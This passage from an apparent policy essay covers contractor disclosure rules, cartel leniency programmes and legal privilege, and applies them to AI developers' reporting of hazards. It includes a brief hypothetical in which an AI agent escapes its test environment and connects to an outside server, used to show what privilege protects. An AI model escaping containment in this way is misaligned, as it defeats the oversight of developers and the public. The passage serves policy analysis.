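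This combination is close to the layered penalties that Arlen and Kraakman recommend, but it has gaps. Small businesses and sellers of commercial products must report what they find but need not run the internal control system. Other contractors design their own systems and do not need the contracting officer's approval. To punish a weak search, an agency must show that the contractor fell short of a fairly general standard.

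#### After the 2025–26 rewrite

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in April 2025. Agencies adopted interim versions while the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, prepared permanent ones. The disclosure clause, 52.203-13, did not change in this first stage. The Department of Commerce's *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53* (2025), a memo to its purchasing staff, keeps the part on improper business practices with minimal deletions and lists the statutory duty to notify among the retained requirements. The only clause it drops from that part concerns whistleblowers under a 2009 stimulus law. The department's *Attachment A* (2025) doesn't include 52.203-13 in its list of altered clauses, and the official regulation still contained the clause's November 2021 text in March 2026.

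In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed permanent text for the same part. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the changes as mainly stylistic, though the clause may be renumbered. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* confirms that contractors would still need a code of ethics and conduct.

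The wording of the debarment ground is less settled. A copy on CustomsMobile shows that it was still in the codified regulations in February 2026. The Defense Department switched to a rewritten version of the surrounding part on 17 February, under its memo on Part 9. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) lists that part among those for which the council proposed permanent text in September.

Parts of the scheme could lapse later. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), another of the June proposals, would introduce regular reviews of requirements that no statute imposes. The 2008 Act requires contractors to report crimes and overpayments. As commenters noted at the time, it doesn't require them to report violations of the civil False Claims Act or send reports to an inspector general, and it doesn't make failing to report grounds for debarment. The councils added these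 provisions as a matter of policy.

### How much evidence is "credible"?

The councils first proposed that contractors report when they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone had committed a crime. Many commenters objected that this standard could mean little more than suspicion and would produce a flood of trivial reports.

After talking to industry representatives, the Justice Department's criminal division suggested changing the standard to "credible evidence". The councils adopted it as a higher standard that gives a contractor time to check whether evidence is believable before deciding to report. They also rejected a request to cover "potential" violations because they expected too many unnecessary reports.

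Before reporting, the contractor need only take the steps it reasonably considers sufficient to tell whether the evidence is credible. It doesn't have to carry out a complex investigation. It can then report and continue investigating, which the Justice Department expected inspectors general to encourage.

Commenters proposed deadlines of 30, 60 and 90 days. The councils rejected a fixed period because they saw no clear way to decide when it should begin. The standard they adopted instead has the same problem. A contractor can't be late until it decides for itself that its evidence is credible, so a company that wants to delay can keep checking the evidence.

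The rule doesn't define the term either. Miller reported in an earlier version of his paper that some contractors notified his office as soon as they learned of a possible problem, while others finished investigating first. He preferred early notice, and his staff would let a contractor complete its own review if it kept them informed. Early notice also let the two sides agree on how to measure the damage before the contractor spent money on a method the office couldn't accept.

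Three invented cases show how the standard might work.

Suppose an anonymous caller tells a company's hotline that a site manager is billing the government for hours nobody worked. The company needn't report this allegation yet, but it does have to check it, because the clause requires due diligence in detecting crime. It could compare the timesheets with the site's entry gate records. If several employees billed full days when they never entered the site, and they had no approved work elsewhere, the company probably has credible evidence of fraud. It doesn't need to identify the caller or work out the total loss before reporting. If the gate records match the timesheets and the caller gave no further details, the company probably never has to report the allegation.

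An audit can reveal an overpayment without showing whether anyone committed fraud. Suppose an internal auditor finds that the company overcharged an agency by $400,000 because it applied an old price list. The company must tell the contracting officer and return the money, even though a clerk may have just picked the wrong file. If the auditor then finds an email in which a manager noticed the error and told staff to leave it, the company has credible evidence of a false claim and must also tell the inspector general. The Justice Department argued for including overpayments in the rule partly because a company could then report one without first deciding whether anyone had committed a crime.

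In the third case, an employee tells the company's lawyers that he paid for a federal official's hotel after the official approved an invoice, but denies asking for anything in return. He has first-hand knowledge and no obvious reason to invent the payment. If expense records show it, the company probably has to report. His denial bears on whether the payment was a bribe, but the company must report illegal gratuities as well. The company might reasonably take a few days to check the records, but waiting months to learn whether he had paid for other trips would be much harder to justify.

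The threat of debarment applies only once a principal knows of the evidence, so it doesn't cover a company whose junior staff hide a crime from their managers. But if the head of compliance reads the hotline report and the entry records, the company can hardly claim that no principal knew.

### What the GSA received

Miller's office began accepting disclosures on the day the rule took effect. The two versions of his paper give the office's totals as of dates five months apart.

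| Total up to | Disclosures | Cases closed | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2011 | 47 | 17 | More than $1.7 million |
| 31 May 2012 | 59 | 24 | More than $3.4 million |

Disclosures averaged about 15 a year for the first three years, then 12 arrived in five months, a rate of 29 a year. Five months is too short to establish a trend. The money roughly doubled while the office closed only seven more cases, so the early totals were a poor guide to what the disclosures were eventually worth. The Defense Department's inspector general had also shared ten other disclosures with the GSA by May 2012.

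In most cases, the contractor described the problem as an overpayment, and some contractors didn't mention the disclosure rule. Miller thought this was because a company that admits to having credible evidence of fraud may later face that admission in court. His staff therefore ignored the label and looked at the facts. Some contractors reported only to the contracting officer, who passed the report on. Miller warned that if a company settled a matter this way and evidence of fraud came out later, his office would not treat the report as an adequate disclosure.

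The usual outcome was a demand for repayment. By May 2012 the office had referred only one of the 59 disclosures to the Justice Department for possible civil or criminal action, and none for suspension or debarment. The government did suspend one contractor that had made a disclosure, in connection with an indictment on related facts. Most disclosers seem to have faced modest consequences for reporting. The figures don't show whether this was because the GSA was lenient or because the matters were not serious.

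A single disclosure can greatly affect the total recovered. In three later disclosure cases, closed between January and March 2017, the GSA Office of Inspector General recovered $96,381, $452,185 and $3,129,879. Together, that is about as much as the office had recovered in its first three and a half years. The largest case, which the office classified as a false claim, accounted for 85% of the money. The other two involved pricing, a common problem at the GSA because many of its contracts require sellers to disclose their commercial prices and pass on certain discounts.

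The pricing cases and the repayments resemble the minor violations that companies disclosed to the EPA, but at least some contractors reported matters that were expensive to admit, such as a false claim worth $3.1 million.

#### Exclusion for silence

The rule's main threat is debarment for failing to disclose, but agencies can use it only in narrow circumstances. The councils wrote that late disclosure would become an issue only if the government found the violation independently and the contractor had known about it. They also thought an agency was unlikely to exclude a company without first deciding that a violation had occurred.

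An agency in that position will usually have grounds to exclude the contractor for the fraud itself. It may therefore have little reason to add a charge of failing to disclose, which requires proof of what a principal knew and when. Counting only the debarments based on failure to disclose would therefore be a poor measure of the threat. A contractor that earns most of its revenue from the government could fail if it lost that business for three years, so even a small chance of exclusion may influence it.

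### Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act

Contractors also have to consider that their own employees could sue. The False Claims Act lets a private person who knows of fraud against the government sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files the suit in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days, often extended to years, to investigate and decide whether to take it over. A company that loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

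The Act also lets a court reduce the damages from triple to double if the company cooperates fully and reports within 30 days of learning the facts, before any proceedings begin and before it knows of an investigation.

Suppose a company overcharges an agency by $1 million. If an employee sues and wins, the company owes $3 million plus penalties, and the employee, with a 20% share, gets $600,000. If the company puts the chance of this at 30%, staying silent costs it about $900,000 on average. The discount alone wouldn't persuade it to report, because it would still owe $2 million. But if the agency simply asks for its money back, as the GSA usually did, reporting costs about $1 million. Reporting would then be cheaper if the chance of losing a suit were only slightly above 30%, even before the company considers debarment.

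It is less clear whether a disclosure protects the company from a whistleblower. Contractors who commented on the 2008 rule believed that voluntary disclosure could prevent a later suit, but Miller wrote that a disclosure had no legal effect on pending or future suits. If he is right, a company could report, repay the money and still be sued by an employee. One commenter described a defence contractor that reported an overpayment to the payment office. The office told the company it was mistaken, but a whistleblower later sued over the same matter.

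Two other changes could each have brought more contractors forward without the disclosure rule. Whistleblower suits became much more common, with the Justice Department counting fewer than 400 new ones in the 2008 fiscal year, more than 600 in 2011 and 979 in 2024. Congress also extended the Act in May 2009, five months after the rule took effect, so that a company could be liable for knowingly keeping an overpayment. The growth in suits is the weaker explanation, because most suits concern healthcare, not purchasing. The 2009 change applies directly to the overpayments that contractors most often reported to Miller's office.

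### What the increase in reports proves

The GSA received 15 to 29 reports a year under the rule, while the Defense Department, which spends far more on contracts, was receiving fewer than ten a year under its voluntary programme. This comparison favours the rule, but the two agencies buy different things from different companies, and the GSA figures don't cover any period before the rule.

The totals for the two schemes also cover different kinds of report. The voluntary programme turned away contractors that came forward because they expected the government to catch them. The 2008 rule has no such filter, and it doesn't even exempt matters that the government already knows about from an audit or a lawsuit, although Miller accepted that such reports might be redundant. Some of the additional reports may therefore be late confessions that the old programme would have refused and that give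 no early warning.

Other disclosures may be refunds that contractors would have made without the rule. Contractors had a duty to return overpayments before 2008, and some said they were already settling problems with contracting officers. If a company now sends the same information to an inspector general, the number of disclosures rises although the government learns nothing new. Sending it to an inspector general can still be useful. The councils wanted inspectors general to receive these reports because a contracting officer is in no position to judge whether an employee has committed a crime. An investigator who has seen the same error in five other contracts may question a refund that looks innocent to the person managing one.

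Companies may also report small matters to protect themselves. The threat of debarment makes silence risky even when the evidence is weak, and a minor disclosure does a company little harm. The GSA's single referral to the Justice Department is consistent with this. The councils had predicted that companies would not flood inspectors general with trivial reports. The GSA received only 59 reports in three and a half years, so the councils were right about the number of reports there.

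The most serious gap is the lack of data on violations that contractors do not disclose. If disclosures rise from 10 to 30, contractors may be hiding less fraud, or there may be more fraud to report. The GSA's totals also omit how long each company knew about its problem before reporting it, which a test of early disclosure would need. The National Reconnaissance Office's inspector general claimed that reports came earlier, but outsiders cannot check this without published dates.

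Neither that office's account nor Miller's compares contractors under the duty with similar contractors who were not. A researcher could try this comparison because in 2008 the clause applied only to contracts worth more than $5 million. If disclosures jumped after the change among companies with contracts just above that amount, but not among those just below it, that would be good evidence that the clause made a difference. The test would be imperfect because the threat of debarment applies to both groups. Like the EPA's files, it would also provide no information about audits that companies decided not to do.

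## Leniency for the first cartel member to confess

The records of the contractor rule can't show what companies kept hidden. Researchers who study price-fixing have the same problem, but they have three decades of cases and some ways around it. A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Many competition authorities promise full immunity from fines to the first member that reports the cartel. Confessing is voluntary, but the offer gets companies to admit serious offences, which the EPA's policy rarely did.

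### Why each member fears the others

Suppose two firms, A and B, have secretly fixed their prices. Each would be fined 100 if convicted, and the authority has a 20% chance of discovering the cartel without help. Continuing the cartel would bring each firm a further 60 in profit, so if both stay silent, each expects to gain 60 − 20, or 40. A confession ends the cartel and convicts both firms, but the first to confess pays nothing. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose 50.

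| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A gains 40, B gains 40 | A loses 100, B gets 0 |
| A confesses | A gets 0, B loses 100 | A loses 50, B loses 50 |

If A trusts B, it stays silent, because gaining 40 is better than gaining nothing. If A expects B to confess, it should confess too, because losing 50 is better than losing 100. With these numbers, A should confess once it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that B will. B makes the same calculation and knows that A is making it, so a small doubt can grow. In a larger cartel, each member has more partners who might confess. In a cartel of five, if each of the other four has a 20% chance of confessing, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them will.

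An investigation makes waiting riskier. If it raises the chance of discovery to 50%, silence is worth only 10 to each firm, and A should confess if it thinks there is more than a 17% chance that B will. Above a 60% chance of discovery, A should confess even if it trusts B completely. The firms don't know how much evidence the authority has, so a bluff can work. In Sauvagnat's model (*Prosecution and Leniency Programs*, 2010), an authority can obtain confessions by opening an investigation that would have failed without them.

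A firm that broke the law by itself would gain 40 by staying silent and nothing by confessing, so it would keep quiet however generous the immunity.

The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo explains in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that cartel members, unlike a lone criminal who can avoid witnesses, have to coordinate with and monitor one another, so each ends up with evidence against the rest. Because they can't enforce their agreement in court, they depend on trust and the threat of a price war against anyone who cheats. Leniency lets a member that plans to undercut the others also escape the fine. Spagnolo therefore thinks it can deter cartels with much lower fines than those needed to make price-fixing unprofitable. He favours giving the whole benefit to the first firm to report, because this sets each member's interests most sharply against the group's.

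The consultancy Oxera's *Truth or dare* (2018) points out that leniency also gives cartel members a reason to keep documents they might otherwise destroy, because a firm with few documents may fail to qualify or get worse terms. Critics of disclosure duties expect firms to write less down, whereas leniency encourages firms to keep records if they expect to need the evidence one day.

### The American and European rules

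The US Department of Justice has had a leniency policy since 1978, but very few firms applied under the original version. It gave the department a lot of discretion, so a company that confessed couldn't be sure how it would be treated. The department made three main changes to the policy in 1993.

- Immunity became automatic for the first member to report, if no investigation had begun.
- A firm could also obtain leniency after an investigation had begun, if it was the first to report and the department did not yet have evidence likely to secure a conviction.
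- Immunity for the company now covered its directors, officers and employees if they cooperated.

Price-fixing is a crime for individuals in the United States, so without the last change the managers who knew most would have had good reason to oppose a confession. In 1994 the department also let individuals apply on their own. An employee who does so is protected, but the company and the employee's colleagues are not, so they may all race to confess first.

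Spagnolo reports that leniency applications increased more than tenfold after these changes. The vitamin cartel shows how much a firm can gain by applying. Rhône-Poulenc cooperated and paid no US fine in 1999, while Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million and BASF paid $225 million.

The European Commission introduced its own programme in 1996, but it initially made the same mistake as the US. Reductions were discretionary, and firms that had led a cartel could not get full immunity. In 2002 the Commission guaranteed immunity to the first applicant and extended the offer to ringleaders that had not coerced others into joining. Unlike the US programme, the European one also gives smaller reductions to firms that come forward later with useful new evidence. EU competition law punishes only companies, so individuals do not face jail under it.

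In April 2022 the US Justice Department began requiring leniency applicants to report promptly after discovering the offence, counted from when the company's board or lawyers first learned of it. Previously, a company could wait for months and lose nothing as long as no other cartel member confessed first. Now it can lose immunity by waiting, which should push companies that have just found an offence to report sooner. But the condition could deter a company that has already delayed, since it may conclude that it has nothing left to gain by confessing.

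### Estimating what happens to hidden cartels

The rise in confessions and convictions doesn't prove that leniency reduced price-fixing. As Spagnolo notes, convictions could also rise because there were more cartels, and a policy that deterred every cartel would produce no convictions. Researchers can observe only discovered cartels, so they look for patterns among them that would be hard to explain unless the undiscovered ones had changed too.

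One way to evaluate a leniency policy is to track how many cartels are discovered over time. Suppose 100 cartels are active and the authority finds 10% of them a year. If leniency raises the rate to 16%, the authority finds 16 in the first year. If leniency also discourages new cartels, and the number of active ones eventually falls to 50, the authority will find only eight a year at the same 16% rate. An early rise in discoveries followed by a fall therefore suggests that the policy has improved both detection and deterrence.

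In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Nathan Miller (2009) applied this reasoning to every US cartel prosecution from 1985 to 2005. Discoveries peaked after the 1993 changes and then fell, and his statistical tests supported both effects. This is probably the best evidence in favour of the US policy. However, it comes from one country and one change of rules, so anything else that exposed an unusual number of cartels in the mid-1990s could have produced a similar pattern.

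Another method is to measure how long discovered cartels had lasted. Suppose half of all cartels would survive two years and half ten. If leniency makes the fragile ones collapse at once, the authority will find only the durable ones, and the average age of discovered cartels will rise. Over time, leniency should shorten the durable cartels' lives too, and the average should fall. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang developed this idea in a 2009 model, and several researchers have since tested it.

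The early European evidence was discouraging. Brenner (2009), in *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program*, examined 61 cartels that the Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. Investigations became about a year and a half shorter after the leniency programme began in 1996, which suggests that confessions gave officials better information. But Brenner found no increase in the number of cartels detected or in how long they had lasted, and so little sign that leniency was breaking up cartels or deterring them. The 1996 programme did not guarantee immunity, which may explain why it did less than the American one.

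*Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels* (Zhou, 2011) studies the European Commission's 2002 leniency reform using data on 126 cartels. It separates cartels that existed before the reform from those that formed afterwards. The duration of discovered cartels rose soon after the reform, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a later fall, but only five of the European cartels had formed since 2002, so Zhou relied on 40 American cartels that had formed after the US reform to test it.

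A more recent study, *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024), has a better comparison group. The EU introduced leniency in 1996, but Spain did so only in 2008, so cartels confined to Spain show how cartels might have changed without it. The study compares 151 EU cases with 92 Spanish ones and estimates that leniency raised the duration of discovered cartels by about 98% in the short run and reduced it by about 57% in the long run. Leniency also raised fines. Unlike Brenner, the study found weak evidence that investigations took longer, perhaps because officials had more evidence to read.

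These results fit the theory well, but there are two reasons to treat the long-run figure with caution. A cartel that formed in Spain after 2008 and appears in data ending in 2018 can't have lasted much more than ten years, so recent cartels will tend to look short-lived whatever the policy. Borrell and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether leniency has made the most stable cartels, which remain undetected, even more stable.

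#### Laboratory cartels

Researchers can see every cartel in a laboratory experiment. The participants, usually students, act as firms and earn money according to their profits. They can agree on prices, cheat on the agreement or report it. The researchers compare groups playing with and without leniency.

Harrington and Chang (2012), in *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program*, summarise several of these experiments, including Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) and Bigoni and colleagues (2012). Leniency generally led to fewer cartels, but in some experiments the cartels that did form charged higher prices than cartels without leniency. Leniency may have removed the groups with the least trust and left those most able to keep prices high. Or members may have cheated on the cartel less because a partner they cheated could now punish them by reporting it.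 Society can still benefit. If leniency cut the number of cartels from ten to five but raised the average overcharge from 10 to 15, the total overcharge would fall from 100 to 75.

Leniency does not always deter cartels from forming. The review article *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (2023) describes an experiment by Kim and Noussair in which leniency exposed more cartels but did not reduce the number that formed. Leniency also worked less well when participants could talk freely than when the experimenters restricted their messages. Members of real cartels can talk freely, so experiments that restrict communication may overstate the benefits of leniency.

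Another experiment, by Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues, tested whether participants feared the authority or one another. With leniency, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of discovering them by itself, because participants distrusted one another. Without leniency, the chance of outside detection mattered more. A firm with no partners is in a similar position to the participants without leniency, because nobody else can confess first.

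### Most confessions come late

The dates of European leniency applications suggest that cartel members usually confess late, although officials often describe leniency as a race to confess first. *Delays in Leniency Application* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) covers 96 cartels that were eligible for leniency in Europe. In 78 of them, at least one firm applied. More than three-quarters of the first applicants came forward after the cartel had ended, and nearly 40% did so at least a year after. More than half applied after the European Commission had made surprise inspections, so officials already knew of the cartel.

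After a cartel collapses, a member has a reason to delay confessing. It can remain eligible for immunity as long as no partner reports and the authority finds nothing, and it avoids attracting attention if all the members stay quiet. The guarantee of immunity introduced in 2002 seems to have shortened these delays. Gärtner and Zhou found an average delay of 20 months under the 1996 programme and nine months under the 2002 programme, including cases in which the delay ended without an application. They also found shorter delays during recessions.

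Stephan (2009), in *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice*, concluded that the 1996 leniency programme largely failed to persuade members of active cartels to report. Most cases followed or coincided with a US investigation. Among the cases that concerned only the EU, all but one of the cartels had failed before anyone confessed.

Companies in the US may also tend to apply for leniency late. The Justice Department keeps the details of applications confidential, so Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti (2013), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders*, interviewed defence lawyers who had taken companies through the process. The lawyers estimated that 80–90% of applications came after an investigation had opened. Their estimate agrees with the European data that outside detection often comes first.

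The lawyers also explained that firms do race to apply for leniency once an investigation opens. All the members usually learn of it at about the same time, often because subpoenas arrive on the same day. Each company then hires lawyers and investigates itself, and its board hears that it should apply quickly.

Applications before an investigation usually begin with an employee who overhears a conversation or recognises a problem after compliance training. The employee tells the company's general counsel, who may bring in outside lawyers. The board then weighs confessing against the chance that the cartel will stay hidden for the five years until the legal time limit expires. The other members don't know about this, so there is usually no race to confess first. Marshall and colleagues add that a board would not normally pay for an internal investigation unless something had already prompted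 it.

Leniency has a mixed record as a means of early disclosure. It helps authorities prove cases and probably deters some cartels, but most confessions come after the harm is done, and many come after officials already know about the cartel.

### How cartels and authorities adapt

Large companies often collude in several products at once. European decisions from 2001 to 2012 found that Roche had colluded in 13 products and BASF in 11. The US has responded to this pattern since 1999 with "Amnesty Plus", which gives a company that faces prosecution over one product a lower fine if it reports a cartel in another. Under "Penalty Plus", a company that conceals the other cartel risks a heavier punishment if prosecutors find it.

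Marshall and colleagues show that linking products in this way can backfire, because a company may create a minor cartel just to have one to sacrifice. The payoff table above suggests how this could work. Suppose A and B can each cut their fine in the main product from 100 to 60 by handing over the minor cartel. Staying silent about the main cartel is then less risky for A, because it loses less if B confesses or the authority finds the cartel itself. A now stays silent unless it thinks B is more than 62% likely to confess, up from 44%. The authority gets an extra confession about a trivial cartel, but the valuable one becomes less likely to be exposed by a confession. This is a theoretical result. The long lists of companies with several cartels show that these companies had the opportunity, but not that any of them formed a cartel in order to sacrifice it.

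A company can also lie about its other cartels. Prosecutors pursuing a citric acid cartel asked a Roche executive, Kuno Sommer, whether he knew of one in vitamins, and he denied it. Sommer later served four months in a US prison for price-fixing and perjury.

Heavier penalties can also lead companies to spend more on concealment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that collects data from competition authorities, notes that the threat of prison gives individuals a reason to push their firms to confess, but may also lead firms to guard more carefully against detection and defection. There is indirect evidence that cartels spend money to keep their members loyal. *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* cites a study by Heim and colleagues (2022), who found that companies bought more minority stakes in other domestic companies after their countries adopted effective leniency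 programmes. A firm that owns part of a rival loses money when the rival is fined, so it has less to gain from betraying it.

Digital communication could weaken leniency too. A collection from Competition Policy International (2019) asks whether leniency will remain effective if future cartels leave no paper trail to prove their intent.

Leniency can also weaken enforcement, because officials who are busy with confessions have less time to look for cartels that nobody has confessed to. Harrington and Chang cite a 2007 account of the Commission's cartel directorate, which had about 60 staff and 50 cartel cases. If cartel members notice that the authority is searching less, staying silent seems less risky. In Harrington and Chang's model, leniency can even increase the number of cartels when penalties are low and confessions take as much work as other cases. Fragile cartels still collapse,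 but stable ones last longer because their members mainly feared the authority, not one another.

Their model also shows why the number of applications is a poor measure of success. A programme can deter so many cartels that nobody applies, or receive many applications while the number of cartels grows.

### The fall in applications after 2015

That warning matters because leniency applications have fallen. The table below indexes the total to 100 in 2015, using the OECD's published annual growth rates, which exclude the United States.

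| Year | Leniency applications (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 |
| 2019 | 67 |
| 2020 | 36 |
| 2021 | 41 |
| 2022 | 50 |
| 2023 | 79 |
| 2024 | 63 |

Earlier reports covered somewhat different groups of countries but found much the same. The OECD (2022) recorded a fall in applications in most jurisdictions between 2015 and 2020, and the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) put the drop between 2015 and 2021 at 58%. Applications then recovered to 383 in 2023, which the OECD (2025) called the highest level since 2016, but fell by 20% in 2024. Applications to the European Commission, however, rose that year for the fourth year running, according to a senior official cited in *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024* by the law firm A&O Shearman.

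The pandemic explains part of the fall, but applications were already down by a third before 2020. In 2020 surprise inspections dropped by 64% and applications by 46%. The drop in applications fits the payoff table if firms thought the authority was less likely to catch them, although the disruption could also have delayed applications for other reasons.

Private damages claims are another possible cause. Immunity protects a firm from the authority's fine but not necessarily from lawsuits by overcharged customers, who can use the conviction to support their claims. The EU made such claims easier with a directive that member states had to adopt by the end of 2016.

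The effect of damages depends on who pays them. In the example of A and B, if every convicted firm must also pay 30 in damages, including the first to confess, A stays silent unless it sees at least a 56% chance that B will confess. That threshold is up from 44%, because confessing guarantees a lawsuit. If the first to confess is exempt from damages and the other firm still pays, the threshold falls to 34%. Damages then encourage confession, because they increase what a firm pays if the other confesses first.

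Experiments support this distinction. Bodnar and colleagues (2023) found that private damages reduced the number of cartels but made those that formed more stable. The stabilising effect disappeared when the experimenters protected the whistleblower from damages. Since 2004, US law has provided partial protection by letting leniency applicants who cooperate with victims pay only the actual loss, while other cartel members may have to pay three times as much.

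It is harder to show that damages claims caused the worldwide decline in leniency applications. An OECD column in Competition Policy International (2022) reports that the decline accelerated in several jurisdictions that had recently introduced private damages claims. Yet applications fell just as sharply in the United States, where victims have been able to sue for triple damages for more than a century. Something else must therefore have contributed to the American decline, even if new lawsuits may have discouraged confessions in Europe.

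The OECD lists several other explanations. Complex international cartels make cooperation more expensive, since a firm may have to apply in many countries. Authorities may have relied too much on confessions and investigated too little themselves. Leniency may also have worked, leaving fewer cartels to report. The number of new cartel investigations fell by around a third over the decade, which fits either of the last two explanations. The drop in confessions shows that a programme can't count on a steady supply of them, but not that leniency has failed.

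### Informants in place of co-conspirators

An AI developer that holds a dangerous test result has no partner who might confess first, and its rivals are unlikely to report the result because they don't normally see it. The developer is most like a cartel member whose own employee has raised a concern before any investigation. The lawyers' estimate implies that only 10–20% of US leniency applications come about that way.

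Employees, contractors and outside evaluators may know about a hazard, and a victim may notice an intrusion. Any of them could go to an authority before the developer does. An informant can start the process, as in the car glass cartel, where an anonymous tip led the European Commission to inspect several producers in 2005. One of them, Asahi, then applied for leniency and had its fine halved. In 2008 the Commission imposed fines totalling €1.38 billion, a record at the time.

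A developer can have much more reason to report a problem when more people know about it. Suppose ten people know and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will report it is then 40%. In the earlier example, where the penalty for the problem was 100 and the penalty for silence 50, silence would cost the developer 60 on average, while reporting would cost 40. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because ten colleagues share an employer and may all be afraid of the same manager, whereas cartel members are rivals with separate interests.

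A cartel member that confesses escapes a fine, but an employee who reports an employer may gain nothing and lose their career. Sauvagnat cites evidence that whistleblowers often suffer badly at work and at home, and concludes that few will come forward without a large reward.

#### Do rewards work?

In theory, rewards for informants should make it expensive for a company to keep an offence secret. Suppose an informant can claim 30% of a $10 million fine, and ten employees know about the offence. To match what each could earn by reporting, the company might have to pay each of them $3 million. The total would be $30 million, three times the fine. In practice, the company would need to pay less, because an informant can't be sure of receiving the reward.

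In a 2012 laboratory experiment, Bigoni and colleagues found that leniency was effective when the reporting firm received a reward from its partners' fines. The participants played the role of firms and had no jobs to lose, so the experiment provides little evidence about how employees would respond.

There is little evidence from actual cartels on the effect of rewarding informants. South Korea introduced rewards in April 2005 and two months later paid about $63,700 to an anonymous informant who had supplied the executives' names, meeting place and terms of a welding-rod cartel. Britain began offering up to £100,000 in 2008. The US Justice Department now offers up to 30% of a fine above $1 million, and JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement* reports that the department made its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026. The informant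 had helped expose bid-rigging on an online auction platform for used vehicles. These cases show that rewards can produce useful evidence, but not how many of the informants would have come forward anyway or whether companies reported sooner because they feared an informant. The False Claims Act has produced far more suits, but mostly about fraud that had already cost the government money.

Rewards of this kind also suit AI hazards poorly, because they are a share of a fine and a lawful hazard may not lead to one. Without a fine, a thirty per cent share would be worth nothing, and an engineer would have no financial reason to risk a job. The state could pay a fixed sum instead, but it would then have to decide which warnings deserved payment before anyone knew whether they were right.

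Outside evaluators and contractors are closer to cartel partners, because they may hold their own copies of the evidence. But an evaluator that reports a client may lose future business and access to the client's models, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid it to speak. Victims have fewer reasons to protect the developer, but they can't warn of a hazard that hasn't yet reached them, and a company that finds an intruder in its systems may not know whose model was responsible.

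The threat of an informant also gives a developer less reason to report a lawful hazard than an offence. If the same ten people know about a lawful hazard, the developer risks only the penalty of 50 for failing to report it. With a 40% chance of exposure, the expected penalty for silence is 20, which is less than the 25 the developer would lose even by making a protected report. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 50% before the developer gained by reporting.

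## Legal privilege and what it keeps from regulators

An employee can tell an authority that a company has a problem, but the authority will usually need the company's records to prove it. Privilege lets the company withhold some of those records, so critics of disclosure duties expect companies to put lawyers in charge of their investigations.

### What privilege covers

US law has two overlapping protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes obtain work product by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere, but need alone does not overcome attorney-client privilege.

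The leading case on companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's chief in-house lawyer sent a questionnaire to the company's foreign managers, then he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other people. In March the company voluntarily reported the payments to the securities regulator and gave the tax authority a copy of the report. The tax authority demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, and Upjohn refused to hand them over.

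A lower court had ruled that privilege covered only the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. It feared that a broader rule would encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts and create too wide a "zone of silence". The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the employees' answers were privileged. It reasoned that junior employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and often have the facts its lawyers need.

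The ruling protected what employees told the lawyers, but not the payments or what anyone knew about them. Upjohn had already given tax agents the names of everyone it had questioned, so the agents could ask those people the same questions.

Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment. At 2:14 a.m. the engineer on duty writes in the incident log that the agent has connected to an outside server. Two days later she tells the company's lawyer that she warned her manager in March about a gap in the network restrictions.

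| What an investigator wants | Can the company withhold it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The log entry | No | She wrote it as part of her job, not to get legal advice |
| The same log, after she emails it to the lawyer | No | Sending an existing document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged |
| The lawyer's notes of the interview | Yes | They record a confidential communication for legal advice |
| Her answer to "What did you tell the lawyer?" | Yes | The question asks about the communication |
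| Her answer to "Did you warn anyone before the escape?" | No | The question asks about a fact |

The investigator can in principle learn everything the lawyer learned, but only by knowing what to ask. The log gives the time of the escape, but nothing in it would lead the investigator to ask about March. If the engineer gave her warning aloud, the lawyer's notes may be the only written record of it. Without them, the investigator would have to find her, perhaps after she had left the company, and happen to ask the right question.

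US courts treat in-house lawyers much like outside ones, but EU law gives companies less protection. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer were not privileged in a European Commission competition investigation. The court considered a lawyer employed by the company too dependent on it. Communications with independent outside lawyers are privileged if they concern the company's defence. *Akzo Nobel* concerned competition law, and national rules vary, but the same reasoning could apply when the Commission enforces the AI Act. The Commission might then be able to obtain the engineer's interview with an in-house lawyer when an American agency could not.

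### Investigations that the law requires

Companies have a harder time justifying privilege for an investigation that the law required anyway. The D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, considered such an investigation in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014). Harry Barko, who had worked for the defence contractor KBR, sued under the False Claims Act in 2005. He wanted the results of the company's investigation into whether it had defrauded the government by inflating costs and accepting kickbacks on military contracts in wartime Iraq.

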